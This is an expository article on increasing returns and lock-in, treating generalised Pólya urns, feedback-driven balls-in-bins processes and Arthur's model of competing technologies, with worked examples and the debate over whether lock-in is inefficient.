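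Friedman's urn, started with one ball of each colour, shows that increasing returns alone do not make the final share depend on the early draws. Drawing a colour always raises the chance of drawing it again, yet the share always ends at one half. Page's counterexample is an urn of maroon and brown balls in which both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are far stronger. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, while a brown draw adds brown balls in batches that grow over time. The brown share goes to 100 percent whatever the early draws were.

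Page uses an urn with four colours to show that increasing returns are not necessary. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one; green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a colour makes that colour less likely on the next draw. But if each pair is counted as a single colour, this is an ordinary Pólya urn, so the long-run division between the two pairs is random. Page uses this urn to model institutions that create favourable conditions for one another.

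This second argument depends on what counts as an option. Each pair reinforces itself, although no single colour does, so the example still contains reinforcement if a pair counts as an option. With two options and a fixed, smooth urn function, reinforcement also remains necessary in a limited sense. Between two separate stable crossings, the curve must get from below the diagonal back to above it, so it must rise faster than the diagonal somewhere. Showing that history affects the long run therefore requires estimating how strongly past choices encourage similar ones, and at which shares.

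Page adds a more general constraint, which is that a process has the same long-run distribution whatever its history if it has finitely many possible states, follows a fixed rule and can get from any state to any other. This doesn't apply to urns, because every ball stays in the urn and the number of possible contents grows without end. Suppose instead that newcomers could ask only the last thousand adopters, and followed the majority 90 percent of the time. One side's share might stay near 85 percent for a very long time, but the market would eventually switch to the other side, and later switch back. Permanent lock-in in these models therefore depends on old choices continuing to influence new ones.

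### When the shares never settle

The theorem that the share settles at a fixed point requires two colours and a continuous rule, but the share can still settle if the rule has a jump. Suppose every newcomer picks whichever of two options has fewer adopters, and picks red if they are level. The curve jumps from 1 to 0 at one half without meeting the diagonal, so there is no fixed point, but the share still converges to one half. Hill and colleagues also proved results for rules with jumps. Dosi and colleagues explain that the share is known to converge under every two-colour rule except the most erratic ones, whose curves have points both above and below the diagonal in every part of some interval, however small the part.

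Adding a third option is a more serious change because the shares can then move in a cycle. With two options they cannot, because a share that drifts up through 60 percent would have to drift down through 60 percent to get back, and the drift at any given share has only one direction. With three options, the shares move in a plane, where a path can return to its starting point by a different route. Pemantle notes that processes of this kind can and do follow cycles.

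Suppose, for example, that three fashions replace one another in a circle, with B superseding A, C superseding B, and A superseding C. Newcomers like a fashion to be popular, but they like being one step ahead even more. Each newcomer gives a fashion four points for every person who has chosen it and five for every person who has chosen the one it supersedes, then picks the fashion with the highest score. If two fashions tie, the newcomer picks the one that supersedes the other.

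| Choices so far | A | B | C | Newcomers turn to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16 | 1 | 4 | B |
| 84 | 16 | 64 | 4 | C |
| 336 | 16 | 64 | 256 | A |
| 1,344 | 1,024 | 64 | 256 | B |

Each leading fashion reaches 76 percent of all choices so far before the next one begins to overtake it. Newcomers who strongly favoured the highest score without always choosing it would produce much the same pattern, so the jumps in this rule do not cause the cycle.

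To rule out cycles when there are many colours, Arthur and colleagues assume that the expected motion always lowers some quantity, just as a ball rolling downhill always loses height. A cycle would have to return this quantity to its starting value, which is impossible if it always falls. No such quantity exists for the three fashions.

Each turn of their cycle takes four times as many choices as the one before, so each fashion leads for longer as the process runs. An observer who arrives late and watches for a fixed number of choices will probably see no change of leader and could easily mistake the cycle for lock-in.

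## When feedback is strong enough for one option to win everything

In Pólya's urn, a colour with twice as many balls as the other is twice as likely to be drawn next, and neither colour dies out. In *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher let size matter less or more than this by making a colour's chance of gaining the next ball proportional to its number of balls raised to a power *g*.

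One of their examples is a choice between two instant messaging services that don't work well together, so newcomers tend to prefer the one with more users. If 60 people use one service and 40 use the other, the next newcomer has a 55 percent chance of picking the larger one when *g* is 1/2, 60 percent when *g* is 1, and 69 percent when *g* is 2.

### The three regimes

With two colours, the slope of the urn function at an even split is *g*, so an even split is a stable fixed point when *g* is below 1, and the shares converge to it. When *g* is above 1, the even split is unstable and one colour's share goes to 100 percent. Pólya's urn has *g* = 1, the boundary between these two cases.

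When *g* is above 1, one colour stops gaining balls altogether after some finite number of draws. This is a stronger result than its share going to zero, because a colour that came up only on draws 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would gain infinitely many balls while its share vanished. In *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, Oliveira credits the result to Khanin and Khanin, who were modelling the growth of neurons. They also found a threshold at *g* = 1/2, which determines whether the lead keeps switching between colours.

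| Power *g* | Long-run shares | Does the lead change for ever? | Do both colours keep gaining balls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | Equal | Yes | Yes |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Equal | No | Yes |
| 1 | Random | No | Yes |
| Above 1 | 100% and 0% | No | No |

When *g* is between 1/2 and 1, one colour eventually takes a permanent lead in balls, as can happen in Friedman's urn, so an observer can predict the shares but not which colour will lead. Even when *g* is below 1/2, a lead can last a long time. Oliveira shows that at *g* = 1/4, if one colour starts with a clear majority in a large urn, the time until the other overtakes it grows as the cube of the initial number of balls.

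### Rubin's clocks

Herman Rubin found a way to treat the colours as independent processes, which gives a short proof that one colour must take over when *g* is above 1. Each colour has its own alarm clock. While a colour has *j* balls, its clock rings after a random wait that averages 1/*j*^*g* minutes. The colour then gains a ball, and the clock starts again with a shorter average wait. The waits are *exponential*, which means that however long a wait has already lasted, the time remaining has the same distribution as at the start.

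Suppose *g* = 2 and there are three red balls and two black. Red's clock rings at an average rate of 3² = 9 times a minute and black's at 2² = 4. For exponential waits, the chance that red rings first is its rate divided by the total, 9/13, which is also the urn's probability of adding a red ball. If red rings first, its rate rises to 4² = 16. Black's clock is still running, but exponential waits are memoryless, so we can treat it as if it had just started. The next ball is then red with probability 16/20, as in the urn. So the order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the sequence of colours in the urn.

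Starting from one ball with *g* = 2, the waits for one colour add up to an average total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 minutes. A total with a finite average is almost surely finite, so each clock would ring infinitely often within a finite time if left to run. The two totals are independent and have continuous distributions, so they almost surely differ.

Suppose red's total is 1.2 minutes and black's is 1.9. Infinitely many red balls arrive before 1.2 minutes, but only finitely many black ones do. The urn's draws are these arrivals in order, so every draw happens before 1.2 minutes, and black's later arrivals are never drawn. After the last black arrival before 1.2 minutes, every draw is red.

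The same argument works for every *g* above 1, because the sum of 1/*j*^*g* is then finite. When *g* is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, and so is the average total waiting time. Oliveira shows that the actual total is also infinite, which doesn't follow from the average alone. Neither clock rings infinitely often in a finite time, so both colours keep gaining balls for ever.

### The general condition

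Rubin's argument doesn't require a power. Let *F*(*j*) be the weight of a colour with *j* balls, so that its chance of gaining the next ball is its weight divided by the total weight. According to Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, one colour takes over with probability one if the sum

1/*F*(1) + 1/*F*(2) + 1/*F*(3) + …

is finite, and with probability zero if it is infinite. The initial stock makes no difference to this. The corresponding sum with *F*(*j*)² in place of *F*(*j*) determines whether one colour eventually leads for good, which explains the threshold at 1/2.

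Some rules fall between Pólya's urn and complete takeover. A weight of *j* × log(*j* + 1) grows more than proportionally, but the sum is still infinite. Both colours keep gaining balls, yet the share of one approaches 100 percent. Gottfried (2024), in *Theory and Application of a Pólya Urn with Non-Linear Feedback*, calls this a *weak monopoly*; in a *strong monopoly*, the losers stop gaining balls. Gottfried also allows each colour its own feedback function. A strong monopoly then occurs if the sum is finite for at least one colour, and any colour with a finite sum can win.

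### Starting with one ball of each colour

When *g* = 2 and the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the chance that black never gains a ball is

1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … = π/sinh(π) ≈ 0.27.

Each factor is the chance of drawing red when the urn holds one black ball and 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on red balls. The factors approach 1 so quickly that their product stays above zero. Red is as likely as black never to gain a ball, so in about 54 percent of histories every later draw is the same colour as the first.

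For Pólya's urn the corresponding product, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, goes to zero.

The first colour drawn can also win after losing some draws. Its total chance of winning, calculated with Rubin's clocks, is 88 percent when *g* = 2. If the second draw matches the first, which happens four times in five, the chance rises to 98 percent. If the second draw differs, the colours are level again and the chance falls back to 50 percent.

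### How safe is an early lead?

Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer, in *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, calculated the chance that a colour with a small lead eventually takes over. The table gives their results for urns that start with 200 balls. For comparison, the column for Pólya's urn gives the chance that the leader ends up with the majority.

| Initial stock | Pólya's urn (*g* = 1) | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2 |
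|---|---|---|---|
| 101 against 99 | 56% | 58% | 60% |
| 105 against 95 | 76% | 84% | 89% |
| 110 against 90 | 92% | 98% | 99% |

Raising *g* from 1 to 2 makes little difference to how likely a small lead is to survive. The main change is that the leader wins everything rather than a majority.

Mitzenmacher and colleagues also proved that the lead needed for a given chance of winning grows as the square root of the number of balls in the urn. At *g* = 2, a colour has an 84 percent chance of winning if it leads by 8 balls in an urn of 200, or by 82 in an urn of 20,000. These leads correspond to shares of 52 percent and 50.2 percent, so a colour with 52 percent of the larger urn is almost certain to win. Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* shows that a colour holding 52 percent of a very large urn is extremely unlikely ever to fall back even to 51 percent.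 The trailing colour always has some chance of recovering, but *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* notes that this chance should shrink as the initial number of balls grows.

### How long the contest lasts

A takeover that is certain to happen may still take a very long time. Drinea and colleagues calculated that if *g* = 1.1 and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance that either colour makes up more than 80 percent of the balls is still below 80 percent when the urn reaches a million balls. In Pólya's urn, that chance would be 40 percent.

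Near an even split, the drift widens a gap between the shares in proportion to *N*^(*g* − 1), where *N* is the number of balls. At *g* = 2 the gap doubles each time the urn doubles in size, but at *g* = 1.1 the urn must grow about a thousandfold to double the gap. Oliveira found that the chance that the eventual loser still holds at least, say, 20 percent of a large urn falls in proportion to 1/*N*^(*g* − 1), so halving that chance at *g* = 1.1 also takes about a thousandfold growth.

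The same power determines how likely the loser is to end with many balls. For *g* = 2, starting with one ball of each colour, the chance that the loser ends with more than *n* balls is about 0.76/*n* when *n* is large. This chance falls so slowly that the loser's average final count is infinite, even though in most histories the loser never gains a ball. The average comes mostly from rare histories in which the colours stay close for a very long time. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (Forbes, 2023) found the same power law in simulations with more than two colours.

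A larger initial stock also slows one colour's takeover. When Drinea and colleagues started with 1,000 balls of each colour at *g* = 2 and ran the urn up to a million, the distribution of shares looked more like that for *g* = 1.1 than that for *g* = 2 starting from a single ball of each colour. Much of the speed at *g* = 2 comes from the first few draws, when a lead of two balls to one is a large advantage.

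The eventual winner usually becomes clear long before it takes over. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, measured the length of a contest by the time of the last tie, after which one colour leads for good. At *g* = 1.1, the chance that a tie is still to come after *t* draws falls in proportion to 1/*t*^0.6. If the number of draws grows a thousandfold, this chance shrinks by a factor of about 60, while the chance that the loser still has a fifth of the balls only halves. In a market with weak increasing returns, an observer might therefore be able to name the winner long before the market looks like a monopoly.

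### When one option is better

Suppose that red has an intrinsic advantage that doubles its weight for any given number of balls. When *g* is below 1, red's share converges to a predictable value, which is 80 percent for *g* = 1/2 and 99.9 percent for *g* = 0.9. At *g* = 1, it converges to 100 percent. In each case, the better option is certain to finish ahead, whatever happens early on.

Jiang and colleagues point out that this certainty disappears when *g* is above 1, because the inferior option can then take everything. At *g* = 2, a colour's weight in each draw is the square of its number of balls, multiplied by a factor that is half as large for black as for red. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, black still wins about 20 percent of the time, and in about 10 percent of all histories it wins every draw. Jiang and colleagues apply this to web pages that compete for users'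 bookmarks. If a page's popularity attracts further bookmarks strongly enough, a poor page can beat a better one, so the number of bookmarks becomes a doubtful guide to quality.

Luck matters less when the urn starts with many balls. Gottfried shows that the initial shares then nearly always determine the winner, unless they are close to certain boundaries. In this example, the boundary is two black balls for each red one. Above that ratio, black's greater numbers outweigh red's advantage.

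An advantage for one colour shortens the contest when *g* is below 1, but Jiang and colleagues found that it makes very long contests more likely when *g* is above 1. At *g* = 2, the chance that a tie is still to come after *t* draws falls in proportion to 1/*t*^1.5 if the colours are equally attractive, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if they are not. Early luck can bring black close to the two-to-one boundary, where its greater numbers almost cancel red's advantage. The urn may stay near that ratio for a long time before red catches up.

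### A short list of outcomes

When *g* is above 1 and neither colour has an intrinsic advantage, an observer knows before the first draw that one of the two colours will end up with everything. There are far fewer possible outcomes than for Pólya's urn, but the final share is no easier to forecast. If the colours start level, each wins with probability one half. The forecast of red's final share with the smallest average squared error is then one half, which is always wrong by 50 percentage points, compared with a typical error of 29 points for Pólya's urn. If ten colours started level, each would have a one in ten chance of winning.

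Strong feedback makes early draws more informative. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, knowing the first draw removes 58 percent of the variance in the final share at *g* = 2, compared with 33 percent in Pólya's urn. But the variance at *g* = 2 is larger to begin with, so the typical forecast error after one draw is still larger, at 32 percentage points compared with 24.

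## Arthur's model of competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur's model of adoption adds a reason for each choice, where an urn function gives only its probability. Every adopter compares two technologies and takes the one with the higher payoff. Only the order in which people with different tastes arrive is random.

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall concluded that, when firms have increasing returns, the market would go to whichever firm got a good start, but he could not say which that would be. Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that he realised in the 1980s that one could treat the growth of such a market as a random process, in which small events would steer the market towards one firm or another. Four leading journals rejected his 1983 working paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. Page reports in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and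 Lock-In* that it now has over 13,000 citations.

### Payoffs and defections

Technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Each adopter keeps the old equipment until it breaks down, then has to choose A or B and sticks with that choice. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Arthur calls them R-agents and S-agents, but "A-lovers" and "B-lovers" are easier to remember. Payoffs also depend on nA and nB, the numbers of adopters who have already chosen each technology.

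| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-lover (R) | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| B-lover (S) | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is greater than bR, and bS is greater than aS. r and s measure the value each earlier adopter adds. They are positive under increasing returns, zero under constant returns and negative under diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because it becomes more expensive once the best dam sites are in use.

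Arthur's observer doesn't know when each person's old equipment will break down, so to the observer each new arrival is equally likely to be an A-lover or a B-lover.

Under increasing returns, an A-lover defects to B when bR + r·nB is greater than aR + r·nA. Rearranging this gives

nB − nA > (aR − bR)/r.

Similarly, a B-lover chooses A when nA − nB exceeds (bS − aS)/s. The stronger an adopter's taste is compared with the value of one more fellow user, the larger the lead the other technology needs to win them over.

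Suppose A-lovers value A at 29 points and B at 10, B-lovers value A at 10 points and B at 39, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value for everyone. A-lovers choose B when its lead exceeds (29 − 10)/2 = 9.5 adopters, so B must lead by at least 10. B-lovers choose A when its lead exceeds (39 − 10)/2 = 14.5, so A must lead by at least 15.

### A random walk between two barriers

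As long as neither lead is that large, everyone follows their own taste. A's lead rises by one when an A-lover arrives and falls by one when a B-lover arrives, so it is a random walk. Once A leads by 15 or B leads by 10, both types choose the leading technology, and its lead can only grow. Probabilists call these two points *absorbing barriers* because the walk cannot return to the range between them after reaching one.

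If adopters keep arriving, the walk is certain to reach a barrier. A run of 25 A-lovers would end the contest from any position, and such a run almost surely occurs eventually. The contest would never end in some sequences, such as strict alternation between the two types, but together these sequences have probability zero.

The chance that A wins follows from the fact that the walk is fair. Each step is as likely to go up as down, so the average lead stays at zero. If A wins with probability *p*, the lead at the end is 15 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and therefore

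15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 10/25 = 40 percent.

This is the *gambler's ruin* problem, in which two players with 10 and 15 coins bet one coin at a time on fair tosses until one of them runs out. The player with 10 coins wins everything with probability 10/25. In general, if A-lovers defect when B leads by *L* and B-lovers defect when A leads by *M*, A wins with probability *L*/(*L* + *M*). A is less likely to win in this example because its supporters defect at a smaller deficit.

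A similar argument gives the average time to lock-in. From a lead of *d*, the next lead is *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, and the average of their squares is *d*² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by 1 per adoption on average, so the average number of adoptions before lock-in equals the average squared lead at lock-in:

0.4 × 15² + 0.6 × 10² = 90 + 60 = 150.

In general, the average time to lock-in is *L* × *M* adoptions, but the time varies widely. Half of all such markets lock in within about 112 adoptions, while one in twenty takes more than 400.

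Lock-in happens long before the market looks like a monopoly. If A reaches its lead of 15 at the 151st adoption, it has 83 users and B has 68, so A's share is only 55 percent. Everyone after that chooses A, but its share reaches 90 percent only after another 529 adoptions.

Adoptions in Arthur's model all have the same influence until lock-in and none afterward, whereas early draws from Pólya's urn have far more influence than later ones. When A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (*d* + 10)/25, so each adoption before lock-in raises or lowers that chance by 4 percentage points.

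The model also differs from the urns in that adopters respond to the lead in numbers rather than to the share. A lead of 15 is a share of 55 percent after 150 adoptions, but only 50.5 percent after 1,500. As the market grows, the range of shares in which tastes matter shrinks towards an even split, and adopters behave more and more as if they followed the majority. Arthur's model therefore ends with one technology dominant. Pólya's urn need not end with one colour dominant, although Castaldi and Dosi write in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty* that it does.

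The odds of 40 to 60 also depend on both types being equally common. If one type is more common, the walk drifts towards the technology that type prefers. The formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A a 40 percent chance of winning when the types are equally common, 87 percent when 55 percent of adopters are A-lovers, and 98 percent when 60 percent are.

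### Constant and diminishing returns

Under constant returns, earlier choices do not affect payoffs, so every agent adopts the technology they naturally prefer and the walk has no barriers. A's lead behaves like the lead of heads over tails in repeated fair coin tosses, and each technology's share converges to one half.

Under diminishing returns, adopters switch away from a technology that has become too popular. If each earlier adopter in the example subtracts 2 points instead of adding them, A-lovers switch to B once A leads by 10, and B-lovers switch to A once B leads by 15. Both types then choose the technology that is behind, which reduces the lead, so these thresholds are called *reflecting barriers*. A's lead always stays between −15 and 10, so after 10,000 adoptions the shares are within a tenth of a percentage point of an even split.

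Arthur compares the three cases on whether the outcome is predictable, ergodic, efficient and flexible. An outcome is *efficient* if, roughly speaking, adopters never pass over versions of a technology that would have had higher payoffs than the ones they chose. It is *flexible* if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoffs, made at any stage, can still affect how many people choose it later.

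| Returns | Necessarily efficient? | Necessarily flexible? | Predictable? | Ergodic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

The market is inflexible under constant returns because each adopter prefers one technology by a fixed margin, which a tiny subsidy doesn't overcome. Under diminishing returns, a subsidy moves a barrier that the market repeatedly reaches, so it affects later choices, though not the long-run shares.

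Under increasing returns, each adoption makes lock-in harder to undo. When A's lead reaches 15, a B-lover gains only 1 point by choosing A instead of B, so a subsidy of 2 points for B would bring B-lovers back. A hundred adoptions later, B-lovers prefer A by 201 points and A-lovers by 249. A subsidy of 200 points would then change nothing, while one of 250 would make everybody choose B. Arthur warns that, for this reason, a government that tries to balance two such technologies by subsidising the one that has fallen behind is on a "razor-edge".

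A government that favours one technology does better to act at the start. A 2-point subsidy for B before anyone has chosen would lower A's chance of winning only slightly, from 40 to 36 percent, but the same subsidy would have no effect once A was well ahead.

*Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) reports simulations in which lock-in usually survived even when the value of earlier adoptions changed by orders of magnitude. The worked example suggests why. If the value that B-lovers place on each earlier adopter falls to a hundredth, they keep choosing B until A leads by about 1,450, so they still choose A if it already leads by 5,000. When a still larger change broke the lock-in, the market tended to move entirely to the other technology, although it could return to a balance if it was large enough. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that escaping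 lock-in usually takes an influence besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions.

### When increasing returns do not produce a monopoly

The proof that one technology takes over relies on an endless supply of adopters. If the market in the example had only 100 adopters, they would run out before lock-in about 55 percent of the time. Arthur adds that the result is otherwise fairly robust. It holds for more than two technologies, for instance, and when payoffs rise along curves rather than straight lines, provided adopters still defect once a rival technology's lead reaches a fixed size.

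Lock-in can fail to occur if returns level off. Suppose that in the example a technology stops improving once it has 50 users. A can still take over if it gets 15 ahead while B has no more than 35 users, and B can take over if it gets 10 ahead while A has no more than 40. But once A has more than 40 users and B more than 35, neither type will ever defect. The market then behaves as it would under constant returns, and the two technologies end up with equal shares.

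A monopoly may also fail to form if adopters demand an ever larger lead before they defect, because the barriers then move apart. The largest excursions of a fair random walk after *n* steps are about √(2*n* ln ln *n*), which is roughly 2,300 after a million steps. If the barriers widen much faster than this, the walk may never reach them. They would widen that fast if adopters responded to market share rather than to the size of the lead. If A-lovers defect only when B has 60 percent of the market, B needs a lead of 200,000 after a million adoptions. A market that already had many users of both technologies, in roughly equal numbers, would then probably stay evenly divided.

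The outcome is unpredictable only if adopters differ in their tastes. If everyone had the same tastes, the order of arrival would not matter and an observer could work out the winner beforehand. Stronger differences also delay lock-in. If A-lovers held out until B led by 20 and B-lovers until A led by 30, A's chance of winning would still be 40 percent, but lock-in would take 600 adoptions on average instead of 150.

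If adopters have a range of tastes instead of falling into two types, the barriers become gradual, because a growing lead wins over more and more of them. Arthur suspected that monopoly would then depend on how similar their preferences were. Bassanini and Dosi (1999), in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, show that increasing returns without an upper limit are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly. The long-run outcome depends on how strong the returns are relative to the differences among adopters.

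Unlimited returns aren't necessary, since one side can win before the returns run out, as in the case of the technology that stops improving at 50 users. They aren't sufficient either. Suppose that a technology's payoff rises by the same amount each time its number of users doubles. The payoff has no upper limit, but one technology's advantage over another depends only on the ratio of their user numbers, so a technology with two million users has the same advantage over one with a million as a technology with 200 users has over one with 100.

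Suppose also that the strength of people's preference for A over B follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal distribution, centred on indifference. A technology's chance of attracting the next adopter is then proportional to its number of users raised to a power *g*. This is the feedback rule that Drinea and colleagues studied, with *g* equal to the strength of the returns divided by the spread of tastes. The market therefore tends towards an even split if tastes are so varied that *g* is below 1, and one technology takes over if they are similar enough that *g* is above 1.

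Differences in ability can have a similar effect to differences in taste. Bassanini's *Localized Technological Change and Path-Dependent Growth* studies an economy where experience with one technology makes it costly to switch to a better one. The economy's growth still becomes ergodic if its members' technological capabilities differ enough.

In practice, markets where users benefit from each other rarely settle into stable sharing. Bassanini and Dosi (1998) suggest that this is because markets can approach a monopoly faster than they approach any shared outcome, whereas the usual explanation is unlimited increasing returns. In Arthur's model, the loser's number of users is fixed after lock-in, so its share falls to a quarter when total adoptions quadruple. Under constant returns, the same growth only halves the typical distance from an even split. A market heading for an even split may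 therefore still be unsettled when a new technology transforms the competition. Counting monopolies only among settled markets would then overstate how often increasing returns lead to monopoly.

### Inefficient or merely unpredictable

Arthur's model is best known for the idea that a market can end up with an inferior technology. This is separate from the claim that the outcome is unpredictable, and either can be true in the model without the other.

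Arthur's 1989 article gives a numerical example in which the outcome is predictable but inefficient. Liebowitz and Margolis examine it at length in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. All adopters have the same payoffs. The first gets 10 from A and 4 from B, and therefore chooses A. That makes A more attractive to the next adopter, and so on. But B improves faster with use, and would give a higher payoff than A if about 30 people or more had adopted it. An observer who knows the payoffs can predict from the start that everybody will choose A, whatever order they arrive in, and that adopters in a large market will be worse off as a result.

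On Arthur's island, by contrast, which side of the road drivers will settle on is unpredictable, but the outcome does no harm because either side is as good as the other once everybody uses it.

In the example with A-lovers and B-lovers, the average adopter would be 5 points better off if everyone used B instead of A, because each A-lover would lose 19 points and each B-lover would gain 29. B is more likely to win, but the market locks in to A in 40 percent of histories, and an observer cannot tell beforehand which technology will win.

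Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence by how much harm they do. In the first, the past shapes the present without making anyone worse off. In the second, people regret an earlier choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people could have recognised and achieved a better outcome but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third kind as a market failure, and they think it is rare. Castaldi and Dosi regard this as justifying whatever happened by assuming that rational people would not have allowed anything worse. Both sides accept that history can affect which technology prevails, so their dispute is mainly about efficiency.

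### Foresight and ownership

Arthur's adopters do not need to think about the future, because later adoptions do not affect their payoffs. They also cannot wait. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if adopters could wait and understood how payoffs rise, everyone would want somebody else to go first.

Expectations matter much more when people choose a standard, since its value depends on who joins later. Arthur thought that expectations would usually make the market less stable, because a belief about which standard will prevail can be self-fulfilling even if it has little basis. In the abstract of his 1989 article, he adds that even rational expectations can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

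Liebowitz and Margolis reply that foresight can prevent a bad outcome. If payoffs depend on the final number of users, and everybody knows that B will be better in a large market, then everyone can choose B from the start. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by switching alone. But if people choose without seeing what others do, everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium, since a lone user of B would get only 4. People therefore need to know the payoffs and also be able to count on one another to choose B.

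Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to all and that no one can set their price. If someone owned B in the numerical example, they could pay the first adopter a little over 6 points to choose it, continue to subsidise early users, and recover the money from later ones. A's owner could do the same, but Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the owner of the better technology can afford to spend more, because that technology will eventually create more wealth. For the market to stay with an inferior technology, someone must know that the alternative is better and yet fail to profit from that knowledge, which they consider "very restrictive conditions".

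This argument is a serious objection to the claim that lock-in will often be inefficient, at least for technologies that someone can own. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the outcome is hard to predict. Farrell and Klemperer write in *Coordination and Lock-In* that competition between incompatible networks is at first sensitive to both firms' offers and random events, and later tips towards a monopoly that newcomers find hard to challenge. If one technology was clearly more valuable, knowing how much each owner could spend would help an observer predict the winner. But if A and B are about equally valuable, their owners can afford similar subsidies, and small events may still decide which technology wins.

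## What makes the outcome easier or harder to forecast

When two technologies enter an empty market, the first few customers can decide which one wins. If each technology already has a million users, the next few customers hardly matter, even if people choose by the same rule. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many users each technology already has, as well as the rule.

### Initial stock

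If Pólya's urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final red share has a standard deviation of 0.29. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the standard deviation is

√(0.5 × 0.5/2,001) ≈ 0.011.

The limit is still random, so the urn fails Arthur's test of predictability. But a forecast of 50 percent now has a typical error of about 1 percentage point, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

The initial number of balls matters only relative to the number each draw adds. An urn that starts with 1,000 balls of each colour and gains 1,000 per draw behaves exactly like one that starts with one of each and gains one per draw.

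Under other rules, the number of balls already in the urn also determines whether drift or chance has more influence. Drift moves the share by about the same amount when the urn grows from 10 balls to 20 as when it grows from 10,000 to 20,000. Chance moves the share much less in the larger urn, because random deviations average out over many draws. Near an even split, they typically move the share by about 11 percentage points in the first case and a third of a point in the second.

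A large urn therefore follows a nearly deterministic path. Franchini gives its equation, in which *x* is the share, *N* the number of balls and *f* the urn function:

d*x*/d*N* = (*f*(*x*) − *x*)/*N*.

Suppose that every newcomer follows the majority of three earlier adopters, and that technology A starts with 60 percent of a large market. Solving the equation gives A a share of 70 percent when the market reaches 4.6 times its starting size, 80 percent at 13.5 times, and 90 percent at about 43 times.

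A colour's initial lead predicts the winner more reliably when the urn starts with more balls in the same proportions. Under the feedback rule with *g* = 2, a colour's chance of gaining the next ball is proportional to the square of its number of balls. A colour that starts with three balls against two has an 80 percent chance of winning everything. With 30 against 20, the chance is 99 percent, and with 300 against 200, the chance of losing is less than one in a billion. Franchini and Balzan (2022), in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*, describe the same effect when newcomers usually follow a majority. If the market has two stable shares, the chance of ending at the one farther from the starting share falls exponentially as the initial number of customers grows.

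The winner remains random, however large the stock, when the starting shares lie on the boundary between those that favour one option and those that favour another, an exception noted in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023).

A forecaster therefore needs to measure the starting shares accurately enough to tell which side of a boundary they are on. Suppose two equally good technologies have two million users between them and *g* = 2. A technology with 50.1 percent of the users is almost certain to win, but someone who knows the shares only to the nearest percentage point would see both at 50 percent and could not name the winner.

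### Step size

In Pólya's urn, each draw moves the red share a fraction of the way towards 100 percent if the ball is red, or towards 0 if it is black. This fraction shrinks as the urn grows. Suppose instead that the fraction is a constant, *s*. With *s* = 10 percent, for example, a red draw takes the red share from 50 to 55 percent, and a black draw takes it from 50 to 45 percent. With a constant fraction, the red share must end at 0 or 100 percent.

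This is because a share that settled at, say, 40 percent would have to stop moving, but with *s* = 10 percent, every draw near 40 percent moves it by about 4 or 6 points. A short calculation completes the proof. If the red share is *x*, it rises by *s*(1 − *x*) with probability *x* and falls by *sx* otherwise. The average change is zero, so the share is a martingale and converges almost surely. The average squared change is

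*x* × *s*²(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*) × *s*²*x*² = *s*²*x*(1 − *x*).

The quantity *x*(1 − *x*) is zero only when one colour has everything. Each draw leaves the average of *x* unchanged and raises the average of *x*² by *s*²*x*(1 − *x*), so it multiplies the average of *x*(1 − *x*) by 1 − *s*². After many draws this average is close to zero, so red's share must approach 0 or 100 percent. Because the average share never changes, red wins with a probability equal to its starting share.

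The average of *x*(1 − *x*) falls to a hundredth of its initial value after about 460 draws when the step size *s* is 10 percent, and after about 46,000 when *s* is 1 percent. Smaller steps delay the takeover but do not change each colour's odds of winning. If the colours start level, a forecast of 50 percent is eventually wrong by 50 points, as it is under strong feedback.

The same calculation works when the step size changes, because draw number *n* multiplies the average of *x*(1 − *x*) by 1 − *s*ₙ². The product of these factors goes to zero exactly when the sum of the squared steps is infinite. Pemantle published this criterion in 1990. In Pólya's urn the steps are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The sum of their squares is finite and the product of the factors is 2/3, so the share can settle anywhere.

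For each draw to move the red share 10 percent of the way towards 0 or 100 percent, the urn must grow by a ninth at every draw. Sidorova (2018) proves in *Time-dependent Pólya urn* that such an urn eventually yields only one colour. Each red draw raises the red share to at least 10 percent, so the share cannot fade to zero if red keeps coming up. With slower growth, an urn can either settle on one colour or keep yielding both. If draw number *n* adds *n* balls to an urn that starts with one of each colour, every draw is the same colour in about 29 percent of histories, but the share can also settle strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

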